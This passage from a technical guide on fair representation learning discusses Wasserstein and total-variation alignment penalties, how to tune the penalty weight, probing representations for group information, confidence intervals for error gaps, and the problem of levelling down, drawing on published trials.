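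This restriction blocks the shortcut in the two-encoder example. An ordinary plan can pair group 0's surplus healthy patients with the ill patients in group 1 who have Z = 0. A bi-causal plan has to pair them with a representative sample of group 1's ill patients, two-thirds of whom have Z = 1. The distance is then 0.58 for the lossy encoder and 0.50 for the exact one, so the penalty is lower for the exact encoder.

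The restriction doesn't solve the problem in general. Ghassemi and colleagues prove that if the cost of moving between levels is high enough, the bi-causal distance equals a measure that compares the groups only within levels. But that measure assigns an infinite cost to any movement between levels, so it is finite only if both groups have the same distribution of levels. The proof assumes a plan that moves nobody between levels, which is impossible when the distributions differ.

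With Adult's label rates, the bi-causal penalty favours the wrong encoder. Excluding the part due to moving the labels, which no encoder can change, the distance is 0.199 for an encoder that represents everyone correctly and 0.114 for one that gives every high-earning man the representation of a low earner. For encoders of this kind, the problem arises whenever one group's label rate is more than twice the other's.

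Ghassemi and colleagues compared FairBiT with FairLeap, a simpler penalty that averages the W1 between the groups' predictions over the levels. They used four datasets and averaged ten runs per setting. On all four, FairBiT gave some of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on the bi-causal measure. The table shows two of the datasets, both with gender as the group attribute. The Law School task is to predict first-year grades, and the levels are deciles of the admission test score. The Drug task is to predict whether someone has ever used cannabis, and the levels are stages of education. The within-level column has no clear unit, so its values are comparable only within a dataset.

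| Dataset | Penalty | Predictive performance | Bi-causal disparity | Average within-level disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | None | error 0.76 | 0.047 | 15.4 |
| Law School | FairBiT, moderate weight | error 0.77 | 0.018 | 3.6 |
| Law School | FairBiT, highest weight | error 0.80 | 0.001 | 5.5 |
| Law School | FairLeap | error 0.80 | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| Drug | None | AUROC 0.85 | 0.082 | 6.3 |
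| Drug | FairBiT, highest weight | AUROC 0.81 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Drug | FairLeap | AUROC 0.77 | 0.014 | 1.0 |

On Drug, FairBiT did better on every measure. On Law School, raising FairBiT's weight kept lowering the bi-causal disparity, but the within-level disparity rose from 3.6 to 5.5. At the same prediction error, FairLeap almost eliminated the within-level disparity. Unequal level distributions may be part of the reason, and so may FairBiT's use of squared distances, which give small differences little weight. An error of 0.80 is also poor, because a model that saw only the admission test score had an error of 0.81.

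These experiments didn't condition on the true label or measure error gaps, so they are only indirect evidence for this use. FairBiT also took about two hours to train one Law School model, compared with less than ten minutes for FairLeap, although Ghassemi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their unoptimised code. For a team that has already binned its labels, averaging the within-bin distances is the better starting point. It needs no reweighting, and with true labels it penalises the same within-label W1 that appears in the repaired bound on the error gap.

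## Setting the penalty weight: what trials found

A good value for the penalty weight λ depends on the scale of the features, the second network and the groups' label rates, so no formula gives it in advance. Teams have to find it by trial, and published trials show that this can easily go wrong.

### Cross-entropy against Wasserstein

Only one trial, from 2021, seems to have compared a total variation (TV) penalty directly with a Wasserstein one. In it, Chi and colleagues tested CENet, which uses a cross-entropy discriminator as a stand-in for TV, and WassersteinNet, which uses a critic with clipped weights. They trained both at several penalty weights on five datasets and averaged the results over ten random seeds per setting. They measured predictive performance by R², the share of the variation in the labels that a model explains. R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always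 predicts the average.

They also ran two methods that don't align representations. Bounded group loss (BGL) minimises the overall error while trying to keep each group's error below a cap, ε. CoD limits the coefficient of determination between the group attribute and the predictions, which is the share of the variation in one that the other explains.

WassersteinNet lowered the error gap more reliably than CENet. As λ rose, CENet failed to narrow the gap on Adult, Communities & Crime, and Medical Insurance, and its accuracy also fell noticeably on the first two. On Law School, both methods narrowed the gap only with a large loss of accuracy, perhaps because the features are much noisier for one sex than for the other. On the other four datasets, Chi and colleagues report that their methods gave the best trade-offs between R² and the gap.

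The scores of CENet and WassersteinNet appear only in plots, but those of the other two methods are in a table. Each cell below gives R² first and the error gap second.

| Dataset | BGL, loosest cap | BGL, tightest cap | CoD, loosest limit | CoD, tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.370 / 0.073 | 0.351 / 0.061 | not run | not run |
| COMPAS | 0.151 / 0.009 | 0.148 / 0.007 | 0.115 / 0.009 | 0.103 / 0.006 |
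| Communities & Crime | 0.538 / 0.024 | 0.392 / 0.019 | 0.360 / 0.034 | 0.126 / 0.031 |
| Law School | 0.141 / 0.010 | 0.141 / 0.009 | 0.360 / 0.034 | 0.126 / 0.031 |
| Medical Insurance | 0.686 / 0.014 | 0.680 / 0.015 | 0.269 / 0.021 | 0.271 / 0.020 |

On Adult, caps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 all gave the same result, because both groups' errors were already below 0.2. Tightening the cap to 0.1 narrowed the gap from 0.073 to 0.061. Assuming that men had the higher error, as in other trials on Adult, and that the test set has the same mix of men and women as the whole dataset, we calculate that men's error stayed at about 0.141 while women's rose from 0.069 to 0.080. The model could not meet the cap for men, so the gap narrowed only because predictions for women got worse.

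BGL also lost considerable accuracy on Communities & Crime, where the tightest cap cut the gap by 21% but raised the overall squared error by 32%. CoD did worse than BGL on both measures, both on this dataset and on Medical Insurance. This is not surprising, since CoD limits how strongly predictions depend on the group, not how much the errors differ. It couldn't run on Adult because its memory use grows with the square of the number of people.

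The paper reports eight CoD figures each for Communities & Crime and Law School. Seven are identical across the two datasets, and the eighth differs only in the last digit. Unrelated datasets are unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying mistake. The Law School row looks like the wrong one, because BGL explained only 14% of the variation on that dataset.

The Medical Insurance results depend on very few people. The dataset is simulated, and Chi and colleagues kept only 5% of its men and 50% of its women to make the groups unequal. That left 33 men and 331 women, and a 7/3 split puts about ten of the men in the test set. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a mean squared error measured on ten people has a standard error of about 45% of its true value. A few medical bills are very large, so the real uncertainty is larger. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this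 uncertainty if every seed uses the same 33 men.

It's also unclear whether WassersteinNet did better because of the distance it uses or because its penalty was weaker. Because the critic's weights are clipped, λ = 50 on Adult puts a weight of at most 0.075 on the true W1. In CENet, the same λ means that hiding the group completely can improve the encoder's objective by up to 50 × 0.605, or about 30, where 0.605 is the highest loss the encoder can force on an ideal discriminator. Predicting the average income label for everyone gives a squared error of only 0.19, so an encoder would gain by discarding all its information about income if that were the only way to hide sex. Chi and colleagues attribute CENet's failures to unstable training, which is also plausible, but a penalty that was far too strong could produce the same loss of accuracy.

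I would try a Wasserstein critic first, because in the trial it gave usable results over a wider range of settings. The trial is weak evidence that W1 is the better distance once a team has tuned both penalties.

### When a stronger penalty does worse

Increasing λ brings the distributions closer, at least when training works, but it doesn't always narrow the gap in error rates between groups. Parikh and colleagues showed this in 2026 with networks trained to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in chest X-rays, using sex as the group attribute. To make the label rates more unequal, they removed half of the positive images of women. In the edema test set, 20.5% of women's images and 30.9% of men's then had positive labels.

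One trial used normalising flows to align the representations at three strengths on a scale from 0 to 1, with three seeds per strength. The first four columns of results are for edema.

| Alignment | Strength | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap | Equalised-odds gap, cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.839 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.013 | 0.092 |
| Marginal | 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.018 | 0.070 |
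| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.062 | 0.010 |
| Marginal | 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| Within-label | 0.05 | 0.829 | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.020 | 0.091 |
| Within-label | 0.50 | 0.837 | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
| Within-label | 0.95 | 0.834 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.014 |

With marginal alignment, the equalised-odds gap for edema fell from 0.088 to 0.019 and then rose again to 0.048. Cardiomegaly followed the same pattern.

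A rough calculation explains the rise. Suppose a model flags 75% of positive images and 25% of negative ones, which is about right for an AUROC of 0.84. If those rates were the same for both sexes, the parity gap would be the difference in label rates times the difference in flagging rates, or 0.104 × 0.5 = 0.052. A larger gap means the model flags men more often than women with the same label, and a smaller one means the reverse. Subtracting 0.052 from the measured parity gaps leaves 0.095 with no penalty, then 0.080, 0.018 and −0.043 at the three strengths of marginal alignment. These are close in size to the equalised-odds gaps in the table, which rose once the penalty had replaced an excess of flags for men with one for women.

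Marginal alignment has a turning point, beyond which a stronger penalty widens the error gap. Within-label alignment has none in principle, because complete alignment makes the subgroups' error rates equal. Its gap kept falling up to the highest strength tested, which makes it easier to tune. Marginal alignment at a strength of 0.50 did about as well as within-label alignment at 0.95, but only because 0.50 happened to be near the turning point.

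The same strength would have been a bad choice on other datasets. On the Dutch census data, marginal alignment barely changed the equalised-odds gap at strengths up to 0.1, but made it much wider at full strength. On Adult, every strength gave a wider gap than no penalty, and on COMPAS the differences were within the variation between seeds.

A team watching AUROC would have seen little sign of any of this on the X-rays, where it stayed between 0.829 and 0.839 for edema. The calibration gap rose steadily with strength under both kinds of alignment, which is a reason to use no more strength than needed. The flows in this trial penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than TV or W1, but complete marginal alignment means the same thing under any distance, so TV and W1 penalties can overshoot in the same way. The trial didn't report the error gap, which may be smallest at yet another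 strength because it also depends on the label rates and the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

### Trials on text and college admissions

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) used a different Wasserstein penalty. One network predicts the label, and a second, trained beforehand, predicts the group. Each text gives a pair of internal representations, one from each network. The penalty is the W1 distance between the real pairs and pairs formed by randomly shuffling the representations across texts. If the first representation carries no information about the second, shuffling doesn't change their joint distribution, so the distance is zero.

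This arrangement needs very few group labels. On Bios, a dataset of short biographies, the second network learned to predict gender with 99% accuracy from 1% of the training data. Training it on artificial sentences from another dataset worked almost as well.

The task on Bios is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has. A second dataset, Moji, contains tweets in African American English and Standard American English, and the task is to tell positive tweets from negative ones. The table shows balanced accuracy and the difference between the groups' true positive rates, both in percentage points. When there are several classes, the difference is a root mean square across them. The "group recovered" column shows how often a newly trained classifier could identify a person's gender from the representation.

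| Penalty weight | Bios, accuracy | Bios, gap | Bios, group recovered | Moji, accuracy | Moji, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 14.9 | 98.0% | 72.3 | 38.8 |
| 0.1 | 82.8 | 12.8 | 98.1% | 50.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 11.0 | 96.7% | 75.2 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 11.1 | 91.8% | 71.4 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 11.4 | 86.1% | 70.1 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 12.1 | 77.7% | 67.9 | 5.3 |

On Bios, a weight of 1 gave the smallest gap. Higher weights made gender harder to recover, but accuracy fell and the gap widened slightly. On Moji, a weight of 1 cut the gap by more than three-quarters and also raised accuracy. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 narrowed the gap by another three points but lowered accuracy by seven.

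The odd result on Moji at a weight of 0.1 comes from the rule for choosing a model. Leteno and colleagues picked the training epoch closest to an ideal point that combines the best accuracy with the best fairness, where fairness is 100 minus the gap. At the start of training, the classifier performed at chance, so its accuracy was about 50 but its fairness was nearly perfect. A trained model at the same weight had an accuracy of 73.0 and a fairness of 68.5. If the ideal point was 73.0 and 99.5, the chance-level model was 22.6 points away and the trained one 31, so the rule selected the chance-level model.

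The Wasserstein penalty looked much better than a discriminator on Moji, where the discriminator had an accuracy of 74.5 and a gap of 18.5, but those figures came from earlier work. When Leteno and colleagues tuned both methods themselves on Bios, using a newer language model to represent the text, the two nearly tied. The Wasserstein penalty had an accuracy of 85.2 and a gap of 10.0, and the discriminator had 84.8 and 9.7.

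Neither had the smallest gap in that comparison. A method called Gate, combined with rebalanced training data, reached a gap of 7.3 with an accuracy of 84.4. Without rebalancing, Gate's gap was 16.5, worse than the 13.9 of an ordinary classifier. Its representation revealed gender almost perfectly in both cases. Rebalancing can therefore reduce a gap more than hiding the group does, though adding it to the Wasserstein penalty made no difference. All these results concern true positive rates, not overall error.

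Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague avoided a sweep by adjusting λ during training. Their data were applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine, and they aimed for similar rates of positive predictions across income groups and between first-generation students and others. After each epoch they computed the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one and compared it with a target τ:

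new λ = λ + η × (τ − ratio) / τ,

where η sets the size of the adjustment and λ must stay between 0.1 and 1. With a target of 0.8, a measured ratio of 0.6 and η = 0.1, for example, λ rises by 0.025.

On the larger dataset, of 26,243 applications, the spline-based network had an AUROC of 0.87 with one optimiser, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary network trained against a discriminator. But its parity gaps were larger, at 0.032 for income and 0.037 for first-generation status, compared with 0.006 and 0.004 for the ordinary network. The comparison changed both the type of network and the way of setting λ, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

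The fairness figures also conflict with each other. For income, the paper gives a ratio of 99.25% alongside the gap of 0.032. A ratio of 99.25% would allow a gap of at most 0.0075, even if the model accepted everyone in one group, so the two numbers can't describe the same decisions.

An automatic rule like this is risky when the quantity it tracks can get worse as λ grows. If a team used it to control the equalised-odds gap with marginal alignment, λ might pass the point where the gap starts to widen. The rule would then keep raising λ until it reached the upper limit, widening the gap further. Sweeping λ takes longer but shows how the gap changes across the whole range.

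### A procedure for choosing λ

1. **Start without a penalty.** Train the ordinary model with at least five seeds and record each group's error. If the gap varies between seeds by as much as its own size, the team needs more data before it can tune anything.

2. **Sweep λ on a logarithmic scale.** The values 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and so on up to 100 cover four orders of magnitude in nine steps. Kim and colleagues tried 17 values from 0 to 20, but 11 of them were between 0 and 1. An evenly spaced grid like that can miss the useful range, which depends on the critic's slope limit. Run the whole grid even if the gap starts to rise partway, and extend it if the best value is at either end.

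3. **Repeat every setting with the same seeds.** Games between networks give variable results. When Parikh and colleagues trained a marginal discriminator on the edema images, the equalised-odds gap averaged 0.033 with a standard deviation of 0.025 across seeds. A single run could easily have shown a gap near zero or one twice the average.

4. **Plot each group's error against λ, with the gap below.** The best outcome is a fall in the worse-off group's error while the other group's stays level. If the gap narrows only because the better-off group's error rises, as with the tight cap on Adult, the plot will show it.

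5. **Choose on validation data.** *Validation data* are examples that the team uses neither for training nor for the final test. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a simple rule for its penalty baseline, which is to take the smallest λ that meets the fairness requirement. This suits alignment penalties well, because the costs in calibration tend to grow with λ. The team should set the largest acceptable gap before looking at the results, along with a limit on each group's error. Parikh and colleagues used a similar safeguard when selecting their aligned X-ray models, requiring at least 90% of the ordinary network's AUROC. Such a limit would have ruled out the guessing model on Moji.

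6. **Allow for noise in the gap.** Suppose that the validation set has 2,000 men and 1,000 women, with error rates of 16% and 9%. The gap is 7 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. If nine settings had the same true gap and independent noise, the smallest measured gap would be about 1.8 points too low on average. In practice the noise is partly shared, because every model makes predictions for the same people, so the bias is smaller. The team should still measure the chosen model once on a separate test set and report that figure. To compare two models, it can draw many random resamples of the test set and compute the difference between their gaps on each one.

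7. **Tune simpler methods just as carefully.** For reweighting, multiply the loss on the worse-off group's examples by 1, 2, 4 and 8 and retrain. For BGL, choose caps between that group's current error and the lowest error that a model trained only on that group can reach. Caps above the current error do nothing, and caps below the lowest achievable error can raise the other group's error for no benefit. Give each method a similar number of settings and the same seeds. If reweighting or BGL reaches the target gap with errors as low in both groups, the team can do without the second network.

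## Checking whether the alignment worked

After choosing a penalty weight, a team still has to check whether the groups' representations overlap, whether the error gap fell, and whether anyone now gets better predictions. Any one of these can happen without the others. In some published trials, error gaps were small even though the groups stayed almost fully distinguishable. In others, gaps shrank because predictions got worse for both groups.

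### Why the training discriminator is no evidence

The discriminator's final accuracy, which is already in the training log, is weak evidence of alignment because the encoder was trained against that one discriminator.

In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) trained encoders on Adult with three published adversarial methods, then attacked the finished representations with different networks. The training discriminator for Madras and colleagues' method had one hidden layer of 8 units. Networks of that kind identified the group 72% of the time, while a network with three layers of 200 units reached 85%. MaxEnt-ARL appeared to hide the group perfectly from the kind of network it had trained with, which scored 50%, but an attacker that first applied a simple preprocessing step reached 85%.

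Adversarial training can fail even when a perfect solution exists. Balunović and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which flipping the signs of one group's coordinates makes the groups identical and leaves the label easy to predict. Adversarial training rarely hid group membership across 100 random seeds.

### Probes

A probe is a better test, because the encoder never trained against it. The team freezes the encoder, computes Z for people held out of training, fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. The team can check marginal alignment with one probe for everyone, but needs a separate probe for each label to check within-label alignment.

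A probe can show that alignment failed, but not that it succeeded. By the balanced-accuracy identity, a probe with 70% balanced accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. A probe at 50% rules out very little, since a different one might do better, which is the reason to use several model families. On tabular data, Parikh and colleagues used logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks, and reported the highest score.

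Linear probes alone are not enough to confirm alignment because, like a discriminator without a hidden layer, they can do no better than chance on groups that a larger network separates perfectly.

### Failed erasure on chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues also trained encoders against a discriminator on the edema and cardiomegaly images. Probes still recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95, only slightly below the 0.96 to 0.98 for ordinary networks. Yet with a marginal discriminator the equalised-odds gaps were only 0.033 and 0.037, compared with about 0.10 and 0.09 for ordinary networks in the study's main experiment. Judging by the gaps alone, one would have wrongly concluded that the alignment had worked.

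A head can have a small gap even when the representation Z reveals the group, because the head uses only part of Z. Even in the ordinary edema network, among patients with the same label, probes recovered sex from Z with an AUROC of 0.98 but from the final score with an AUROC of only 0.61. This may not matter if a team releases only scores, but if it shares Z, someone else's head could use the group information that the first head ignored.

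The same study includes an exploratory trial of 51 configurations on edema, each run with a single seed. One technique added random nonlinear features to the representation, then removed the information a linear classifier could use to predict the group. The performance of linear probes fell to near chance, but the best probe still had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91.

In that trial, an encoder with a constant output passed the erasure test, so a probe score is informative only alongside accuracy on the main task. Some encoders that add random noise passed when the probe was given one draw of Z per patient but failed when it was given several. If a system will compute a person's representation more than once, the audit should also use several draws per person.

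Passing also depends on sample size, because the upper confidence limit of the probe's AUROC had to be at most 0.55. With strong within-label alignment, probes on the scores had an average AUROC of about 0.51 for edema and 0.52 for cardiomegaly. Edema passed, with upper limits of 0.54 to 0.545, but cardiomegaly failed, with upper limits just under 0.56. Cardiomegaly has far fewer positive images, so its confidence interval is wider.

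Parikh and colleagues say their findings support *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as showing that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information. They suspect that the benefits reported in earlier work came from removing only some of this information. That is plausible, but they didn't rerun the earlier studies to check.

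### Encoders with known densities

Probes put a floor under TV. Balunović and colleagues get a ceiling by building the encoder from normalising flows, in four steps:

1. Fit a probability density to each group's inputs.
2. Give each group its own invertible encoder. Each z then comes from exactly one input in each group, so its density follows from the density of that input and from how much the encoder stretches the space around it.
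3. Compare the two densities at z. The best possible guesser picks the group with the higher one.
4. Draw samples from both groups and measure how much more often this guesser answers "group 1" for group 1 than for group 0. The difference is TV.

By their formula, about 3,500 samples per group are enough to keep the error in step 4 below 0.05 with 95% confidence. An ordinary encoder doesn't allow this calculation, because many inputs can lead to the same z. The drawback of this method is that the system needs each person's group at prediction time to choose the encoder.

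For categorical inputs, the encoder with the lowest TV matches types of people by how common they are. If three types make up 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 but 20%, 45% and 35% of group 1, TV is 0.30. Pairing the most common type in each group, then the next most common, and so on, lowers TV to 0.05. This matching can pair people with different labels, so the method can also match types separately within each predicted label.

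Parikh and colleagues used such encoders on their five tabular datasets. With marginal alignment on Adult, TV was 0.096, which caps any guesser's balanced accuracy at 0.548. The cap on AUROC is higher. At any cut-off, the share of group 1 that a probe flags can exceed the share of group 0 by at most TV. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second, so it lies at most TV above the diagonal, and the area under it is at most

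1 − (1 − TV)² / 2.

| Dataset | TV | Cap on balanced accuracy | Cap on AUROC | Best probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.096 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.58 |
| Dutch census | 0.023 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.52 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.070 | 0.535 | 0.568 | 0.55 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.038 | 0.519 | 0.537 | 0.52 |
| COMPAS | 0.125 | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.56 |

The paper compares the probes' AUROC with the upper bound on balanced accuracy. The best probe on Adult exceeds that bound, but this isn't a contradiction because AUROC has a different upper bound, and every probe falls within it.

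The caps hold for the fitted densities. If each fitted density is within 0.05 of the true one in TV, the true TV between the representations can be up to 0.10 higher than the calculated one. On Adult, that would raise the cap on balanced accuracy from 0.548 to 0.598. Balunović and colleagues concede that this error is often impossible to calculate and that the effects of poor density estimates are largely unexplored, especially with many features. Probes on real data provide a partial check, because a probe that beats the cap by more than sampling error would show that a density is wrong. Both papers also reduced the inputs to a few features or coarse categories before fitting, and the caps don't cover the information this removed.

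A cap on marginal TV also does not limit the TV within labels. In the same marginally aligned Adult encoders, a probe restricted to people with the same label had an AUROC of 0.85.

### Guarantees with a stated confidence

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, a method that lets the user choose a limit ε on the parity gap of any later classifier, and the probability with which the limit must hold. FRG splits the data in two. On the first part, it trains an encoder, freezes it, and then trains an adversary to predict the group from the representation. On the second part, it computes a confidence interval for the difference between the two groups in how often the adversary predicts "group 1". If the whole interval lies within ε of zero, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns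 "No Solution Found".

Suppose the second part has 5,000 people from each group, and the adversary predicts "group 1" for 52% of group 1 and 48% of group 0. The difference is 0.04, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.06. The encoder passes with ε = 0.10 but fails with ε = 0.05, because the interval extends above 0.05 even though the estimate is below it.

The proof assumes the adversary is the best possible one. The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the chance that a stronger adversary exists, so in practice the guarantee depends on how strong the adversary is. In experiments on three datasets, a trained adversary was good enough for FRG to keep unfairness within the limit across a range of later models and tasks. I would still attack an FRG encoder with other model families before sharing it.

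### What the remaining separation implies for data collection

A team that has measured within-label TV can also use it to decide what data to collect. Alloula and colleagues' theorem about retraining the head on a different mix of the groups puts a number on the effect. If within-label TV is at most ε,

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

With ε = 0.02 and a change in overall accuracy of half a point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 4.5 points.

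This holds for balanced accuracy, which they plot in their experiments. For ordinary accuracy, it can fail when label rates differ. Suppose two equally large groups have positive label rates of 80% and 20%, and Z is the same for everyone. A head trained on the first group labels everyone positive, and a head trained on the second labels everyone negative. TV is 0 and both heads have an overall accuracy of 50%, but switching from the first head to the second lowers accuracy in the first group from 80% to 20%.

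In two large X-ray models, image type (frontal or lateral, for example) separated the representations more than gender or ethnicity did. Balancing the fine-tuning data by image type raised subgroup accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. So if two groups' representations are close within each label but one group still has more errors, replacing some of the other group's data with more data from that group is unlikely to help much.

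### An interval for the gap

Whether the error gap fell is a separate question, and with a small group the answer is often that nobody can tell. Suppose the test set has 2,000 people from group 0, with 200 errors, and 60 from group 1, with 12 errors. The error rates are 10% and 20%, so the gap is 10 points. Its standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 60) = 0.052,

and the usual 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 20.2 points. Newcombe's method suits small groups better, because it combines a separate interval for each group's error rate and allows for lopsided uncertainty. It gives 1.7 to 21.8.

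The 60 people in group 1 account for 98% of the variance, so testing more people from group 0 would barely narrow the interval. Halving its width would take about 240 people from group 1. Luo and colleagues describe a simpler procedure that pairs one person from each group and takes the differences. If nobody appears in two pairs, this procedure uses only 60 people from group 0. The margin of error then grows from about 10 points to 13.

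The interval should be for the signed difference, not the absolute gap. Even if both groups had a true error rate of 10%, samples of this size would show an absolute gap of about 3 points on average.

Now suppose the team adds a penalty, and the errors become 210 in group 0 and 9 in group 1, which reduces the gap from 10 points to 4.5. Both models made predictions for the same people, so the test of the change depends on how many predictions switched between right and wrong. Suppose the new model corrected 5 errors in group 1 and made 2 new ones, and corrected 30 in group 0 and made 40 new ones. The gap then changed by −5.5 points, with a 95% interval from −14 to +3, so the data are consistent with either a large narrowing of the gap or a slight widening.

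In some of Parikh and colleagues' settings on Communities & Crime, one group has as few as 38 positive test cases, so a true positive rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 points before any variation in training. As with the few men in the Medical Insurance data, running more seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty. The spread between seeds measures how much training varies, and a team should report it separately.

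### The threshold can reverse the result

In Parikh and colleagues' trial on the Adult dataset, moving the threshold to 0.5 reduced marginal alignment's equalised-odds gap from 0.40 to 0.06 and raised the ordinary network's from 0.28 to 0.39. This made marginal alignment look far better than the ordinary network, when before it had looked worse, but its accuracy of 78% was about what a model would get by labelling everyone a low earner.

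Any model can close its equalised-odds gap by flagging nobody, though its error gap then equals the difference in label rates.

The team should choose the threshold based on how the system will be used, for example how many patients a clinic can call in, and fix it before comparing models. Plotting each group's error rates over a range of thresholds shows whether the result depends on that choice. Squared error and AUROC within each group don't depend on a threshold, but they don't describe the decisions people will face.

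### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-off group gains, the better-off group loses, or both. Philosophers call it *levelling down* when some people lose and nobody gains. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a worse pattern, in which fairness methods hurt both groups. They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to predict 13 attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing hat", with sex as the group attribute.

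The table shows averages over the attributes, in percent. Each cell lists the better-served group first. The first three rows share one setup, and the last two share another.

| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 / 90.1 | 73.9 / 61.3 | 12.5 |
| Penalty on the gap in mean scores | 94.4 / 87.9 | 56.1 / 52.3 | 3.8 |
| Extra synthetic images | 94.6 / 90.4 | 73.4 / 58.3 | 15.1 |
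| Ordinary, all attributes at once | 93.7 / 89.5 | 72.3 / 57.1 | 15.2 |
| Adversarial | 93.2 / 88.1 | 59.6 / 40.7 | 18.9 |

Of the first three models, the one trained with the penalty ranks best by the gap but did the most harm. The penalty cut the gap by 70%, but the true positive rate fell by 18 points in one group and 9 in the other, and accuracy fell most where it was already lowest. The adversarial method hurt both groups and widened the gap. The synthetic images raised accuracy slightly for both groups, but the gap in true positive rates grew.

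Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A large image network makes almost no errors on its training data, so a fairness constraint computed on those data has almost no error gap to correct. The gap on new images arises because the network generalises better to some groups than to others. They recommend judging a model by its held-out error on the worst-served group and collecting more data for that group. Their argument applies less directly to alignment penalties, which can be large even when training error is zero, but the same recommendations apply.

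Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) make the ethical case against levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can first reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, it can then reclassify some white patients as low risk. If there are 500 future cancers among white patients, lowering the detection rate from 80% to 70% means that 50 more are missed, without helping any Black patient.

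Fairness methods tend to take the second step because changing the predictions a model is least sure of reduces overall accuracy only slightly in either group. A report that gives only the gap doesn't show which group was made worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum rate for every group, such as a detection rate of at least 75%, which a model can't meet by getting worse.

One reply is that their argument works only against strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is all that matters. Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value welfare, and they can say that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall. A pluralist might accept some loss if the inequality itself causes harm, such as stigma or conflict. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for this, but argue that fair machine learning researchers don't collect the evidence needed to justify it. They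 also cite Kuppler and colleagues, who go further and hold that nobody could adequately justify an unequal distribution of prediction errors.

Another reply is that a loss in one group is sometimes needed for a gain in the other. If a clinic can scan only 100 people, flagging fewer from one group frees places for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues exclude such transfers from their criticism of levelling down. In practice, the two are hard to distinguish, since a shared encoder may be unable to lower one group's error without raising the other's. Comparing several models helps. If another model has the same error in the worse-off group and a lower error in the other group, the extra loss was unnecessary.

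I find the argument against levelling down convincing for medical screening, because a missed cancer is no less harmful when the other group's cancers are missed too.

### A checklist

1. **Before training**, set aside separate data for fitting probes, choosing the threshold and the final test. Count the people in each combination of group and label, because the smallest count limits what the test can show.
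2. **Probe whatever will leave the team's hands**: Z if others will build on it, the scores if they are the only output. Use at least one linear model, one tree-based model and one large neural network, within each label if that is what the penalty aligns.
3. **Train the same probes on shuffled group labels** to see what score chance alone produces, and give the best real probe's upper confidence limit, not just its estimate.
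4. **Calculate a TV cap** if the inputs are simple enough for a density model, and state which features and densities it covers.
5. **Give each group's error rate and number of errors** for the ordinary and the penalised model, with intervals for the signed gap and for its change.
6. **Repeat the comparison at nearby thresholds**, and check what share of each group the model flags.
7. **Look at the worse-off group's error on its own.** If it hasn't fallen, the penalty hasn't helped the people it was for, however small the gap.
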